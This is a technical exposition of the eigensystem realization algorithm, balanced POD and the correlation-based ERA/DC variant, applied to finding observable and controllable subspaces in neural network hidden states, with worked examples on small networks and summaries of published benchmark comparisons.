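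| Method | Operations, up to a constant | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition | s³ p m min(p, m) | s² p m |
| Randomized | d s² p m + d² s (p + m) | s² p m |
| Randomized, with Hankel structure | d p m s log s + d² s (p + m) | s p m |
| CUR | κ d³ + κ c d² s (p + m) | s p m |

Here r = s, and κ and c are the numbers of iterations in the two parts of the CUR search.

Minster and colleagues reported large reductions in computing time on a power-grid model with 50 inputs and 155 state variables. They treated every state variable as an output, much as an experimenter might record every hidden unit, and reduced the model to 75 state variables. For a Hankel matrix of 77,500 by 25,000, the full decomposition took 1,634.4 seconds, while a randomized method that uses the Hankel structure took 20.3. First reducing the inputs and outputs to their leading combinations cut the time to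 6.6 seconds. The eigenvalues differed from those from the full decomposition by at most about 0.0003 for the slower randomized method and 0.003 for the faster one. At twice the depth, the matrix was too large to store explicitly, but the randomized methods finished in 41.9 and 18.0 seconds.

Kramer and Gorodetsky tested a chain of 500 masses, springs and dampers with 30 inputs and 30 outputs. For a 15,000-by-15,000 matrix and a model of order 80, the full decomposition took 1,216.8 seconds and CUR took 47.72 seconds. CUR was therefore about 25 times faster, though they mention two orders of magnitude in the paper's introduction. The relative error in the Hankel matrix was 1.56 × 10^-5 with the full decomposition and 4.35 × 10^-5 with CUR. Eigenvalues close to 1 in absolute value agreed with those from ordinary ERA to about six digits, but those of fast-decaying modes agreed less well.

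On a heat-transfer problem, Minster and colleagues found CUR slightly slower than their randomized method (0.83 seconds versus 0.66) and less accurate. CUR's eigenvalues differed from those of the full decomposition by up to 0.009, while the randomized method's matched to about 14 decimal places. They also point out that only the first few Markov parameters reflect fast-decaying modes, so impulse responses contain little information about those modes, whichever decomposition is used.

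## Relating the recovered model to directions in the hidden state

ERA's state variables are abstract coordinates. To relate the two variables recovered from the three-unit network to its hidden units, an experimenter also needs the hidden states that follow each pulse and the gradients of the outputs with respect to the hidden state.

Pulses through E produce only hidden-state perturbations in the controllable subspace. If two of these perturbations differ by a vector in the unobservable subspace, they have the same effect on every later output, so a minimal model represents them by the same state. In the three-unit network, unit 3 does not affect the output, so the perturbations (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 7) correspond to the same model state. Each model state therefore represents a set of hidden perturbations, and these sets form a quotient space, the controllable subspace modulo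 its unobservable part. The dimension of this space is that of the controllable subspace minus that of its overlap with the unobservable subspace, or 3 - 1 = 2 in this network.

The quotient has its own dynamics because A maps unobservable directions to unobservable directions, so two perturbations in the same set remain in the same set one step later. But the quotient is not a subspace of the hidden state, so variable 1 has no single location in that state. The direct modes give the hidden perturbation that accompanies a change in variable 1, and the adjoint modes give the weights for computing its value as a weighted sum of hidden units.

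### Perturbing every hidden unit

The simplest case is E = I, where the experimenter perturbs each hidden unit separately. Then Y_k = C A^k, and the first block column of H(0) is

[Y_0; Y_1; ...; Y_(r-1)] = [C; CA; ...; CA^(r-1)] = O_r

This is the observability matrix in the network's own coordinates, with one column per hidden unit. The experimenter can find the observable subspace without ERA by computing the singular value decomposition of O_r. If r is large enough, the right singular vectors with nonzero singular values form an orthonormal basis of the observable subspace, and the others span the unobservable subspace. For the three-unit network with r = 2, the basis vectors are (0.77, 0.64, 0) and (-0.64, 0.77, 0). A perturbation of size 1 changes the output the most when it is along the first vector, where the squared changes sum to 3.007 over the two steps. Along the second vector,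 they sum to 0.053.

ERA adds a model of how perturbations evolve within this subspace. One block column (s = 1) is enough for this. H(0) is then O_r and H(1) is O_r A, and ERA recovers a 2-by-2 state matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, which can predict responses beyond step r. Using more block columns changes the ranking of the directions. With s = 1, ERA treats all hidden units as equally excited, because each receives one pulse of size 1. With a larger s, H(0) also includes what remains of earlier pulses, so slowly decaying directions get larger singular values.

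Perturbing every unit takes n runs, but backpropagation can produce the same matrix row by row. Row i of C A^k is the gradient of output i with respect to the hidden state k steps earlier. At a fixed point, a backward pass for output i starts with z_0, the transpose of row i of C, and repeats z_(k+1) = A^T z_k. The vectors z_k, transposed, are the rows of O_r for output i. The whole matrix takes p backward passes, one per output, which require less computation than n forward runs if the network has fewer outputs than hidden units.

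Forward pulses in a few directions cannot replace these gradients. In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) consider a linear map of rank d from n state variables to outputs and ask how many samples determine the d-dimensional subspace to which the outputs respond. A set of d random gradients almost always spans this subspace. With fewer than n forward samples in general directions, infinitely many subspaces fit the data, and with n - d or fewer, some are as far apart as two d-dimensional subspaces can be. For a network with 4,096 hidden units and a 20-dimensional observable subspace, 20 gradients of random combinations of the outputs over all r steps are therefore enough. Even 4,000 forward pulses could leave the subspace almost entirely undetermined, because they do not probe the remaining directions.

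### Direct and adjoint modes

With a restricted E, the experimenter can still relate ERA's state variables to the hidden state by matching each factor of H(0) to its counterpart in the network. The model's controllability matrix, S^(1/2) V^T, lists the model states that follow each pulse. The network's controllability matrix, K_s, lists the hidden perturbations that follow the same pulses, and the experimenter obtains it by saving δ(k)/ε at each step of the runs that produced the Markov parameters. A matrix Φ that converts model states to hidden perturbations should satisfy Φ S^(1/2) V^T ≈ K_s. Multiplying on the right by V S^(-1/2) gives

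Φ = K_s V S^(-1/2)

The columns of Φ are the direct modes. Each is a weighted sum of recorded hidden-state responses.

For the opposite conversion, take a hidden perturbation h. The network's later outputs are O_r h, and the model's are U S^(1/2) z, where z is the model state that should represent h. Setting them equal and multiplying on the left by S^(-1/2) U^T gives z = S^(-1/2) U^T O_r h, or z = Ψ^T h with

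Ψ = O_r^T U S^(-1/2)

The columns of Ψ are the adjoint modes, which are weighted sums of gradients. The value of model variable i is the inner product of h with adjoint mode i.

The two sets fit together because

Ψ^T Φ = S^(-1/2) U^T O_r K_s V S^(-1/2) = S^(-1/2) U^T H(0) V S^(-1/2) = I

The direct and adjoint modes form biorthogonal sets, so adding direct mode i to the hidden state changes model variable i by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The modes within one set need not be perpendicular to each other, so adding an adjoint mode generally changes several variables. The sets remain biorthogonal even if the experimenter discards some nonzero singular values.

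For the three-unit network with r = s = 2, the modes are as follows.

| | Direct mode 1 | Direct mode 2 | Adjoint mode 1 | Adjoint mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.771 | -0.637 | 0.771 | -0.637 |
| Unit 2 | 0.637 | 0.771 | 0.637 | 0.771 |
| Unit 3 | 0.569 | 1.475 | 0 | 0 |

Pulses excite unit 3, so it appears in the direct modes and has the largest entry in the second one. It never affects the output, so its entries in the adjoint modes are zero. Someone who looked only at the direct modes would wrongly conclude that unit 3 was important to the model. Looking only at the adjoint modes can lead to the same mistake. Unit 4 of the earlier four-unit network affects the output but never receives a pulse, so it appears in the adjoint modes but not in the direct modes.

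The direct modes can also misrepresent the network's modes. The hidden direction that decays by a factor of 0.9 per step is (1, 0, 0), but converting the model's slow mode to hidden coordinates with Φ gives (1, 0, -0.5). Both are the same state in the quotient. The entry for unit 3 depends on which pulses the experimenter recorded, and changes to -0.35 when r = s = 3. Adding any multiple of unit 3 to a direct mode leaves the model and the biorthogonality unchanged. If the true direction matters, the experimenter can use the hidden state itself as the output, which makes every direction observable, and fit a larger model.

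The product P = Φ Ψ^T converts a hidden perturbation to a model state and back. It is an oblique projection, meaning that what it removes need not be perpendicular to what it keeps. Suppose we replace every recorded hidden response with its projection. Otto and colleagues prove that, among projections of the same rank, P minimizes the sum of the squared errors this causes in the outputs over r steps. The minimum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

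A common alternative is principal component analysis of the hidden responses, which keeps the directions in which the hidden state varies most. If we keep one direction for the three-unit network, the root of the summed squared output errors is 0.267 with the leading principal component and 0.053 with P. The principal component does worse because it partly describes unit 3.

### The equivalence with balanced proper orthogonal decomposition

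Fluid dynamicists compute these modes with balanced proper orthogonal decomposition (balanced POD), a variant of principal component analysis, which they call POD. They use it to reduce simulations with up to about ten million state variables. The method simulates the pulse responses of the original linear system and of its adjoint, which has A^T as its state matrix and C^T as its input matrix. It then multiplies the two sets of recorded states together, decomposes the product, forms Φ and Ψ by the formulas above, and computes the reduced matrices Ψ^T A Φ, Ψ^T E and C Φ.

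Ma and colleagues prove that ERA gives exactly the same reduced matrices at every order. The product of the two sets of states is O_r K_s, which is the Hankel matrix H(0) that ERA builds from the outputs. Similarly, O_r A K_s is H(1), so Ψ^T A Φ equals S^(-1/2) U^T H(1) V S^(-1/2), ERA's formula for the state matrix. For the input matrix, Ψ^T K_s = S^(-1/2) U^T H(0) = S^(1/2) V^T. The first m columns of Ψ^T K_s are Ψ^T E, and those of S^(1/2) V^T are ERA's E_d, so the two input matrices are equal. The same steps with Φ give the output matrix. The equality S^(-1/2) U^T H(0) = S^(1/2) V^T holds even when U S V^T leaves out nonzero singular values of H(0), so the proof also covers truncated models.

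They tested the result on a simulated two-dimensional flow past a flat plate tilted at 25 degrees to the stream. The grid had five nested levels of 250 by 250 points. The input was a localized force near the plate's leading edge, and the output was the entire velocity field, which they compressed to its leading POD modes. With ten output modes, balanced POD took about 42 hours of processor time, including 30 for the ten adjoint simulations, while ERA took about 6.3 hours. Building the Hankel matrix took 7 hours for balanced POD and 0.2 for ERA, because balanced POD computes every block as a product, while ERA copies most of them.

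The models agreed closely but not exactly. The adjoint simulation used an approximation at the outer boundaries of the grid, so the observability Gramian of the balanced POD model was accurate only for the leading modes. A network's gradients can have similar errors if the program uses an approximate derivative for some operation. An experimenter can check for this by multiplying the gradients by the recorded hidden states. The result should match the measured H(0).

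Ma and colleagues also compared ERA models with ordinary POD models. The ERA model with 16 variables predicted the response to a pulse accurately at all times, while a POD model with 30 variables overestimated it at later times. They cite an earlier study of channel flow in which the first five POD modes contained more than 99.7 percent of the energy in the data but produced a model that completely missed a temporary growth of the disturbance. Three balanced modes captured the growth almost perfectly, and ordinary POD needed 17 modes to do as well. Similarly, a hidden-state direction with very little variance could have a large effect on a network's later outputs.

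An experimenter who only wants to predict outputs doesn't need the modes. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) suggests ERA for this case because ERA doesn't require an adjoint simulation. But without the modes, the experimenter can't locate the model's variables in the hidden state or decide where to intervene. Ma and colleagues note that the region where the leading adjoint mode is large can be a good place for an actuator. In a network, the large entries of this mode would indicate which hidden units to perturb.

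The modes can also turn the linear model into a small nonlinear one. At a fixed point h°, the projected network is

z(t+1) = Ψ^T [F(h° + Φ z(t), x(t)) - h°]

with outputs G(h° + Φ z(t)). This model keeps the network's activation functions and its dependence on the input x, so it may remain useful for perturbations or inputs for which the linear model fails. It has only d state variables, although each step may still require evaluating the full update rule F.

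### Modes without gradients

Computing the direct modes requires only storage, but computing the adjoint modes requires gradients, which some software can't provide. One proposed substitute is the pseudo-adjoint modes Φ (Φ^T Φ)^-1, which are computed from the direct modes Φ alone. They are biorthogonal to the direct modes, but they give an orthogonal projection onto the span of the direct modes, rather than one determined by the network's sensitivity.

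In the three-unit network, the pseudo-adjoint modes have nonzero entries for unit 3. If the experimenter perturbs that unit by 1 and uses these modes to convert the perturbation to a model state, the model predicts an immediate output change of about 0.29, but the true change is zero. Ma and colleagues show that models built from pseudo-adjoint modes are generally not balanced, and are least balanced when the true adjoint modes are nearly perpendicular to the direct modes. In the plate flow, the pseudo-adjoint modes resembled the direct modes far more than they resembled the true adjoint modes, and a 30-variable model based on them overestimated the response much as the ordinary POD model did.

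For a moving baseline, the same formulas apply to the two factors of the two-index matrix at a chosen step t0. The resulting modes are specific to t0 and may differ at the next step.

Otto and colleagues replace the pulse responses with hidden states sampled along ordinary trajectories, and the adjoint responses with gradients sampled along those trajectories. For each gradient sample, they choose a random combination of outputs at a random later step and propagate its gradient backwards with the transposed Jacobians, using the same recursion as backpropagation through time. The number of samples needed depends on how many directions account for most of the variance, not on n. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) prefers this method to balanced POD when transients carry the state far from its equilibrium. The resulting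 projection describes variation over typical inputs, but it is not derived from a single matrix A, so it does not give decay rates by itself.

### Two units with the same effect

Redundant units are harder to recognize than units the output doesn't read. Suppose a network has two hidden units that both decay by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the output is their sum. Perturbing either unit by 1 changes the output by 0.9^k after k steps. But perturbing one by 1 and the other by -1 never changes the output, so (1, -1) is an unobservable direction, and the observable subspace is spanned by (1, 1). The minimal model has one variable, which represents the sum of the two units.

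Scores for individual units don't show whether two units have the same effect on the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which applies Gramian-like matrices to a feedforward network, interprets the diagonal entries of the observability matrix's counterpart as a measure of how strongly each neuron affects the output. In the two-unit example, the observability Gramian over a long horizon is [5.26, 5.26; 5.26, 5.26]. Its diagonal gives both units the same high score, but only the off-diagonal entries show that they have the same effect.

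The repeated eigenvalue causes the difficulty. *Controllability and Observability* (Gilbert, 1963) divides a linear system into controllable and observable parts using its normal coordinates, the directions along which A only scales the state. When the eigenvalues are distinct, we can check separately whether each coordinate affects the output through C. Gilbert notes that the conditions are less simple when eigenvalues repeat. Here A multiplies every combination of the two units by 0.9, so any combination can be a normal coordinate, including (1, -1), which C maps to zero.

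If the experimenter perturbs only unit 1, the direct mode points along (1, 0), because pulses never reach unit 2. The adjoint mode points along (1, 1), because the output responds equally to both units. The projection P is [1, 1; 0, 0], which turns a perturbation of unit 2 into an equal perturbation of unit 1. This substitution predicts the output correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network stores the variable in unit 1 alone.

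Exact equality is unlikely in a trained network. If the second unit decays by a factor of 0.89 per step instead of 0.9, the difference (1, -1) becomes observable and the exact rank rises to 2. A perturbation of (1, -1) changes the output at step k by 0.9^k - 0.89^k, which peaks at about 0.037 at step 9. Whether the experimenter should count the difference as a second variable depends on the measurement error and on how large such perturbations are in practice.

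### Rescaling hidden units and outputs

The answer to that question also depends on the scales of the hidden units and outputs. The hidden units' scale is partly arbitrary because a linear state-space layer can compute the same outputs in any state coordinates.

| Result | Outputs rescaled | Hidden units rescaled, same pulses | Hidden units rescaled, pulses of size 1 in the new units |
|---|---|---|---|
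| Minimal order and eigenvalues | Same | Same | Same |
| Unobservable perturbations | Same | Same | Same |
| Singular values | Change | Same | Change |
| Truncated model | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Angles between exact subspaces | Same | Change | Change |

An invertible rescaling does not change exact ranks and subspaces, because it cannot turn a zero response into a nonzero one. It generally does change singular values, which measure size. For example, if two units decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step, and each has its own pulse and output, their Hankel singular values over a long horizon are 5.26 and 1.33. A one-variable model keeps the slower unit. Multiplying the second output by 10 raises its singular value to 13.3, so the one-variable model keeps the faster unit instead. The two truncated subspaces are at right angles, although the full two-variable models agree. Including 100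 copies of the second output would have the same effect, so a vocabulary with many near-duplicate tokens can also change the ranking.

Rescaling the hidden units and their pulses together leaves the responses, H(0) and the singular values unchanged, and the modes describe the same perturbations on the new scale. With E = I, however, experimenters usually add 1 to each hidden unit regardless of its scale. If one unit's values become ten times larger, a pulse of 1 is effectively a tenth as strong, and the associated singular value falls accordingly. Choosing each pulse in proportion to the unit's typical variation avoids this dependence on scale.

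The observable subspace needs more careful interpretation than the unobservable one because it is an orthogonal complement, which depends on how the hidden units are scaled. Suppose we multiply the second of the two redundant units by ten and reduce its readout weight to 0.1. The unobservable direction becomes (1, -10), which is the same perturbation as before. The observable direction becomes (1, 0.1), which as a perturbation is (1, 0.01) in the original scaling instead of (1, 1). Used as weights, however, (1, 0.1) still measures the same sum of the two units. The observable subspace is therefore best understood as the set of measurements that predict the outputs, rather than the set of perturbations that affect them.

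### Principal angles

An experimenter can use principal angles to compare two subspaces, such as the observable subspaces at two fixed points or the spans of the direct and adjoint modes. These angles depend only on the subspaces, whereas the result of comparing basis vectors one by one also depends on which bases were chosen. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector in one subspace and a nonzero vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. If all the angles are zero, the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

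Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, show how to compute the principal angles between two subspaces. If the columns of Q_1 and Q_2 are orthonormal bases of the subspaces, the singular values of Q_1^T Q_2 are the cosines of the angles. The cosine of a small angle can round to 1, so in float32, angles below about 0.02 degrees are indistinguishable from zero. Björck and Golub therefore compute small angles from their sines, which are the singular values of (I - Q_1 Q_1^T) Q_2 when the second subspace has no more dimensions than the first.

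In the three-unit example, the principal angles between the direct and adjoint subspaces are 0 and about 58 degrees. The two planes share one direction, and the nonzero angle comes entirely from unit 3. Making unit 3's values ten times smaller would reduce that angle to 9 degrees without changing the network's outputs. Angles between 0 and 90 degrees therefore mean little until the experimenter has chosen a scale for the hidden units.

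Whether an angle between two subspaces could arise by chance also depends on the number of hidden units. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state typically have no principal angle below about 84 degrees, so a principal angle of 60 degrees between two measured subspaces would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In a network with 20 hidden units, the same angle could easily be due to chance.

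Measurement errors can also rotate the subspaces. Björck and Golub show that, to first order, a relative error of size η in the matrix that spans one subspace changes each angle by at most √2 κ η radians, where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value. If the gradients that span an observable subspace have κ = 1,000 and a relative error of 0.0001, the angles could be wrong by up to 8 degrees. Scaling every gradient to the same length before the comparison leaves their span unchanged and often reduces κ. Scaling can't help if nearly parallel gradients are what make κ large, because the data then barely determine the weakest directions of the subspace.

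## Using data correlations to reduce noise in the realization

Measured responses contain errors, and ordinary ERA magnifies some of them when it divides by small singular values. ERA with data correlations (ERA/DC) first multiplies responses at one delay by responses at another and sums the products over the whole record. Errors that are unrelated from step to step tend to cancel in these sums. Juang, Cooper and Wright (1988), in *An Eigensystem Realisation Algorithm using Data Correlations (ERA/DC) for Modal Parameter Identification*, combined ERA with the idea behind Correlation Fit, an existing technique that uses correlations of the responses instead of the responses themselves.

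### The algorithm

Let H(q) be the block-Hankel matrix with the same layout as H(0) but beginning at Y_q. ERA/DC then takes five steps:

1. Compute the correlation matrices R(q) = H(q) H(0)^T for a range of lags q. Each has rp rows and rp columns, however many block columns H(0) has.
2. Choose a starting lag q and a spacing g, and arrange shifted copies of R in a block correlation matrix M(q), whose block (i, j) is R(q + (i+j)g), with i running from 0 to a and j from 0 to b.
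3. Compute the singular value decomposition M(q) ≈ U S V^T, keeping the d largest singular values.
4. Compute the state matrix A_d = S^(-1/2) U^T M(q+1) V S^(-1/2).
5. Take the first p rows of U S^(1/2) as C_d. For E_d, stack H(0), H(g), ..., H(ag), multiply on the left by S^(-1/2) U^T, and take the first m columns.

*Comparison of Several System Identification Methods for Flexible Structures* (Lew, Juang and Longman, 1991) gives these formulas for a starting lag of zero, and the same algebra works for larger starting lags.

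The method works because correlations of a linear system's responses follow the same dynamics as the responses. Substituting H(q) = O_r A^q K_s gives

R(q) = O_r A^q W_c O_r^T

where W_c is the controllability Gramian. This has the form of a Markov parameter C A^q E, with O_r in place of C and W_c O_r^T in place of E. ERA/DC is therefore ERA applied to a sequence of correlations, and with exact data it recovers the same eigenvalues. The exception is a variable with eigenvalue zero, which disappears from R(q) at any lag that is long enough for the network to erase it.

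### Why the lag matters

Suppose that the measured responses are Y_k + N_k, where N_k is a p-by-m matrix of errors. The errors are white, which means that they have zero mean and are unrelated between steps. For simplicity, let all the entries also be unrelated to one another and have variance σ². Block (i, i') of the measured R(q) is then

Σ_j (Y_(q+i+j) + N_(q+i+j)) (Y_(i'+j) + N_(i'+j))^T

with j running over the s block columns. On average, the products of a response and an error are zero, and so are the products of errors from different steps. But if i' = i + q, both factors contain the same error matrix. Its product with its own transpose averages mσ² I, so the s terms add smσ² I to that block.

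At lag zero, H(q) and H(0) are the same matrix, so noise adds smσ² to each diagonal entry of R(0). On average, this leaves the eigenvectors of R(0) unchanged but raises all its eigenvalues by the same amount, including those that should be zero. At lags from 1 to r - 1, H(q) and H(0) still share r - q block rows, and noise biases the blocks of R(q) where a shared row is multiplied by itself. The bias disappears only when q is at least r, because the matrices then share no block rows.

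Consider the network with responses 0.9^k + 0.5^k, and let each measured response have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, half a percent of the first response. With r = 2, s = 100 and one correlation matrix in M(q), replacing the correlations by their averages gives the following eigenvalues.

| Starting lag | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 | 0.313 |
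| 1 | 0.951 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

At lag 1, only one entry of R(1) is biased, but the eigenvalues are still wrong, now in the opposite direction. Only a lag of r = 2 removes the bias.

The longer lag makes the estimate more sensitive to random errors. Each mode's contribution to R(q) contains a factor λ^q, so fast-decaying modes become weak. In this example, the determinant of R(q) falls from 0.59 at lag 0 to 0.12 at lag 2. The unrelated errors cancel only on average, and those left in a single record affect the eigenvalues more when the modes are weak. A long lag is a good choice when the record is long and the modes of interest decay slowly.

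### ERA as a special case

With a starting lag of zero and only one correlation matrix, M(0) = R(0), ERA/DC gives the same model as ordinary ERA. Lew and colleagues prove this from the singular value decomposition H(0) = U S V^T. The correlation matrix is R(0) = U S² U^T, so its singular values are the squares of those of H(0). Step 4 then gives

S^(-1) U^T H(1) H(0)^T U S^(-1) = S^(-1) U^T H(1) V

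ERA's state matrix is S^(-1/2) U^T H(1) V S^(-1/2), which is the same matrix with the state variables rescaled. The input and output matrices differ by the same rescaling, so the two models predict identical responses at every order, even when the data are noisy.

Zero-lag ERA/DC therefore has exactly the same noise bias as ERA. The bias can seem smaller because squaring the singular values makes any gap between them look wider. In the 2-by-2 example of the earlier section, 3.007 and 0.053 become 9.04 and 0.003, although the data are the same. The state variables are also no longer balanced, because pulses excite them equally and they differ only in how strongly they affect the outputs.

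Anyone using an ERA/DC program should check which lags it includes. Juang, Horta and Phan (1992), in *System/Observer/Controller Identification Toolbox*, describe a MATLAB function, *eradc*, that decomposes only R(0). They recommend it for long records because it saves memory and time, but it does not reduce the noise bias compared with ERA on the same Hankel matrix.

### The 1988 test

Juang and colleagues tested ERA/DC on noisy simulated responses of a structure with five degrees of freedom, or ten state variables. ERA/DC reduced the bias significantly without using extra state variables. Ordinary ERA was about as accurate when it kept extra state variables and discarded them later.

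A one-unit network with responses 0.9^k shows why the extra variables help ERA. Let the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and let s = 100. With r = 1, there is room for only one state variable, and ERA's eigenvalue is R(1)/R(0). Using average correlations, this is

0.9 × 5.26 / (5.26 + 1) = 0.756

where 5.26 is the sum of the squared responses and 1 is the noise term sσ². Noise makes the perturbation appear to decay too fast. With r = 2 there is room for a second variable, and discarding it leaves an eigenvalue of 0.862. With r = 10, discarding nine variables leaves 0.899.

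This happens because noise adds to R(1) as well as to R(0). When r = 1, the noise increases only the denominator. In a deeper matrix, the block rows shared by H(1) and H(0) add a matching term to the numerator, and the two effects almost cancel for this network. In the two-mode example with r = 2, both variables are needed, so neither can be discarded and the bias remains. An experimenter with a deep Hankel matrix and a clear gap in the singular values may therefore gain little from using longer lags.

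### The Mini-Mast comparison

Lew and colleagues compared ERA/DC with three other methods on a computer model of Mini-Mast, a 20-metre truss at NASA's Langley Research Center. They used a model because comparing accuracy requires knowing the correct answer. The model had two torque wheels as inputs, two displacement sensors as outputs, and five modes, or ten state variables. The two slowest modes had nearly identical frequencies of 0.8008 and 0.8014 hertz. The others were at 4.36, 6.10 and 6.16 hertz.

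Besides ERA and ERA/DC, they tested Q-Markov Cover, a related method based on response correlations, and a method by Moonen, De Moor, Vandenberghe and Vandewalle that works directly from general inputs and outputs. ERA, ERA/DC and Q-Markov Cover always decomposed a 120-by-120 matrix. For ERA, this limited the record to 119 time points. ERA/DC could use a longer record because additional block columns of H(0) add terms to the correlations without enlarging the matrix.

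The error measure was the largest singular value of the difference between the true and identified transfer functions at each frequency. It was about 100 times more sensitive to errors in frequency than in damping. For example, a frequency error of 0.01 percent gave a peak about as high as a damping error of 1 percent.

Without noise, ERA and ERA/DC were accurate to within rounding error, while Q-Markov Cover needed more than 2,000 block columns to approach their accuracy. Q-Markov Cover uses nearly the same matrix as ERA/DC but replaces a triangular set of Markov parameters with zeros, which affects its accuracy less as the record grows.

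The low noise level was 5 × 10^-8, or 5 percent of the initial root-mean-square signal, and the high level was ten times greater. With low noise, ERA/DC with about 800 block columns was somewhat more accurate than ERA with 119 time points. With high noise, ERA/DC with about 400 block columns matched Q-Markov Cover with about 1,500. The singular values for ERA/DC still dropped after the tenth when the record was fairly short, but those for Q-Markov Cover did not drop at any length tested.

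The best record length differed between modes. The fastest-decaying mode shrinks to 1.8 percent of its initial amplitude in 10.34 seconds, and the slowest takes 44.16 seconds. With about 800 block columns, the record lasted 25.8 seconds, and for the fastest mode, much of that was only noise. Extending the record beyond that length helped identify the slowest mode but narrowed the gap after the tenth singular value.

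The same conflict appeared when Lew and colleagues increased the damping under high noise. ERA/DC identified all five modes, but increasing the number of block columns from about 60 to 100 made the faster modes less accurate and left the errors in the two slowest essentially unchanged. Q-Markov Cover largely failed to identify the three fastest modes. In a neural network, modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.99 take about 38 and 398 steps to shrink to 1.8 percent of their initial amplitude, so one record length may not suit both. The experimenter can identify the fast modes from a short record and the slow modes from a long one.

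*Variance and Bias Computation for Improved Modal Identification using ERA/DC* (Longman, Lew and colleagues, 1991) extends formulas for the variance and bias of ERA's estimates to ERA/DC. Lew and colleagues did not optimize each method's settings in their comparison, but they recommend using such formulas to adjust them.

The computing times, in seconds on a MicroVAX workstation, show the practical advantage of correlations.

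| Approximate number of block columns | ERA | ERA/DC | Q-Markov Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | | |
| 100 | 150 | 92 | 98 |
| 500 | | 100 | 117 |
| 1,500 | | 114 | 138 |

ERA/DC could process 15 times as many block columns as ERA in about a quarter more time. ERA ran out of memory at 300 block columns, and Lew and colleagues estimated that it would have needed 2,252 seconds to process 1,500.

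The other two approaches in the study, which skip computing pulse responses, did less well. Even without noise, Q-Markov Cover identified the first two modes poorly and missed the rest when it used random inputs directly. The method of Moonen and colleagues was accurate on noise-free data but somewhat worse than the others on noisy data.

Lew and colleagues conclude that ERA/DC gave the best results of the four. However, they tested only the zero-lag version, which is equivalent to ERA on the same Hankel matrix, so its advantage over ERA came from the longer record. The study does not show whether a nonzero lag removes noise bias in practice. They also note that they tested only one structure, and that rectangular data matrices, which they did not use, might have improved ERA's results.

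### What noise means in a neural network

Juang writes that a measured Hankel matrix usually has full rank because of measurement noise, nonlinearity and computer rounding. A deterministic network replayed from a stored state has no measurement noise, because repeating the run gives the same numbers. The errors from nonlinearity and rounding remain, and they can be strongly correlated from step to step, in which case a longer lag may not remove them.

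Nonlinear distortion is the clearest example. For the network h(t+1) = tanh(0.9 h(t)) at the fixed point 0, expanding the response to a pulse of size ε to third order and dividing by ε gives

(1 - 1.42ε²) 0.9^k + 1.42ε² 0.729^k

The error introduces a mode with eigenvalue 0.729, which is 0.9³. With ε = 0.3, this mode has an initial strength of about 0.13. It decays geometrically, as a real mode does, so its correlations do not cancel at any lag. A longer lag weakens it relative to the slow mode, but also weakens real modes that decay quickly. Repeating the measurement with half the pulse size is a better test of whether a mode is real, because the spurious mode should become about four times weaker.

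Rounding errors can also be correlated with the response. When bfloat16 rounding removes a small response, the error at each step is equal and opposite to the true change. If the baseline is moving, the errors may be more irregular, but they are not guaranteed to be white.

Differences between contexts last for many steps. In the earlier example, the decay factor is 0.9 in half of all texts and 0.5 in the other half. If 60 percent of the sampled texts have the factor 0.9, the error in the average response is 0.1 × (0.9^k - 0.5^k), which is never negative. Here the eigenvalues remain correct and only the strengths of the two modes change. If every text had its own decay rate, the sample could change the eigenvalues too.

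Sampled tokens cause more abrupt errors if the two runs do not receive the same text. Even with the same random numbers, the pulse can change the token probabilities enough that the runs sample different tokens. The resulting error begins at that step and can persist for the rest of the text.

Random noise that a network adds to its hidden state at every step has a different effect, because A carries each disturbance forward. The output errors are then correlated across steps even if the noise is white. These correlations contain the same powers of A as the responses, so the errors do not bias the eigenvalues on average once the lag is at least r - 1. But the noise may excite directions that the pulses never reach, and these can appear as extra modes in the model.

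*Filtering and System Identification* uses an instrumental variable to handle coloured measurement noise, which is noise that is correlated across time steps. An instrumental variable is a second set of signals that is uncorrelated with the noise but still carries information about the state. In ERA/DC, the responses at other delays serve as the instrumental variable, which works only if the errors at different delays are uncorrelated.

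If the network can be replayed, the experimenter can get a better instrument by measuring every response twice, with independent random numbers and separate baseline runs. If H_1 and H_2 are the Hankel matrices from the two sets of measurements, the correlation H_1(q) H_2(0)^T has no noise bias at any lag, including zero, provided that the errors have zero mean and are independent between the sets. Errors within a set may be related across steps. Nonlinear distortion and repeatable rounding errors remain because they are the same in both sets.

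### Long records without lost precision

The small decomposition is the advantage that certainly carries over to neural networks. Suppose an experimenter reduces the outputs to 20, perturbs 100 hidden-state directions, and uses r = 50 and s = 5,000. H(0) then has 1,000 rows and 500,000 columns and takes up 2 gigabytes in float32, while R(0) takes up only 4 megabytes. The program can add each block column's contribution to the correlations as the responses arrive, so it never has to store all of H(0).

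The drawback is that rounding can hide directions with small singular values when the program forms R(0) in float32. The condition number of R(0) is the square of that of H(0), so a singular value that is 10^-4 of the largest becomes 10^-8 of the largest, below the float32 rounding unit of about 6 × 10^-8. Directions in H(0) with singular values below about 2.4 × 10^-4 of the largest are at risk, although a decomposition of H(0) itself could still resolve them. Converting the responses to float64 before multiplying them lowers this limit to about 10^-8, well below the error in most float32 measurements.

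A QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into one with orthonormal columns and a triangular one, avoids the squaring. The experimenter adds one block row to H(0) so that the taller matrix contains both H(0) and H(1), then applies the QR decomposition to the transpose of this taller matrix. The triangular factor has only (r+1)p rows and columns, and its transpose has the same singular values as the taller matrix. The first r and last r block rows of the factor's transpose can replace H(0) and H(1) when calculating A_d. The program can update the factor as new block columns arrive. For zero-lag correlations, this method gives the same model as ERA/DC with similar memory requirements and better precision. Forming the correlation matrices explicitly is worthwhile mainly when the experimenter needs nonzero lags or two independent sets of measurements.

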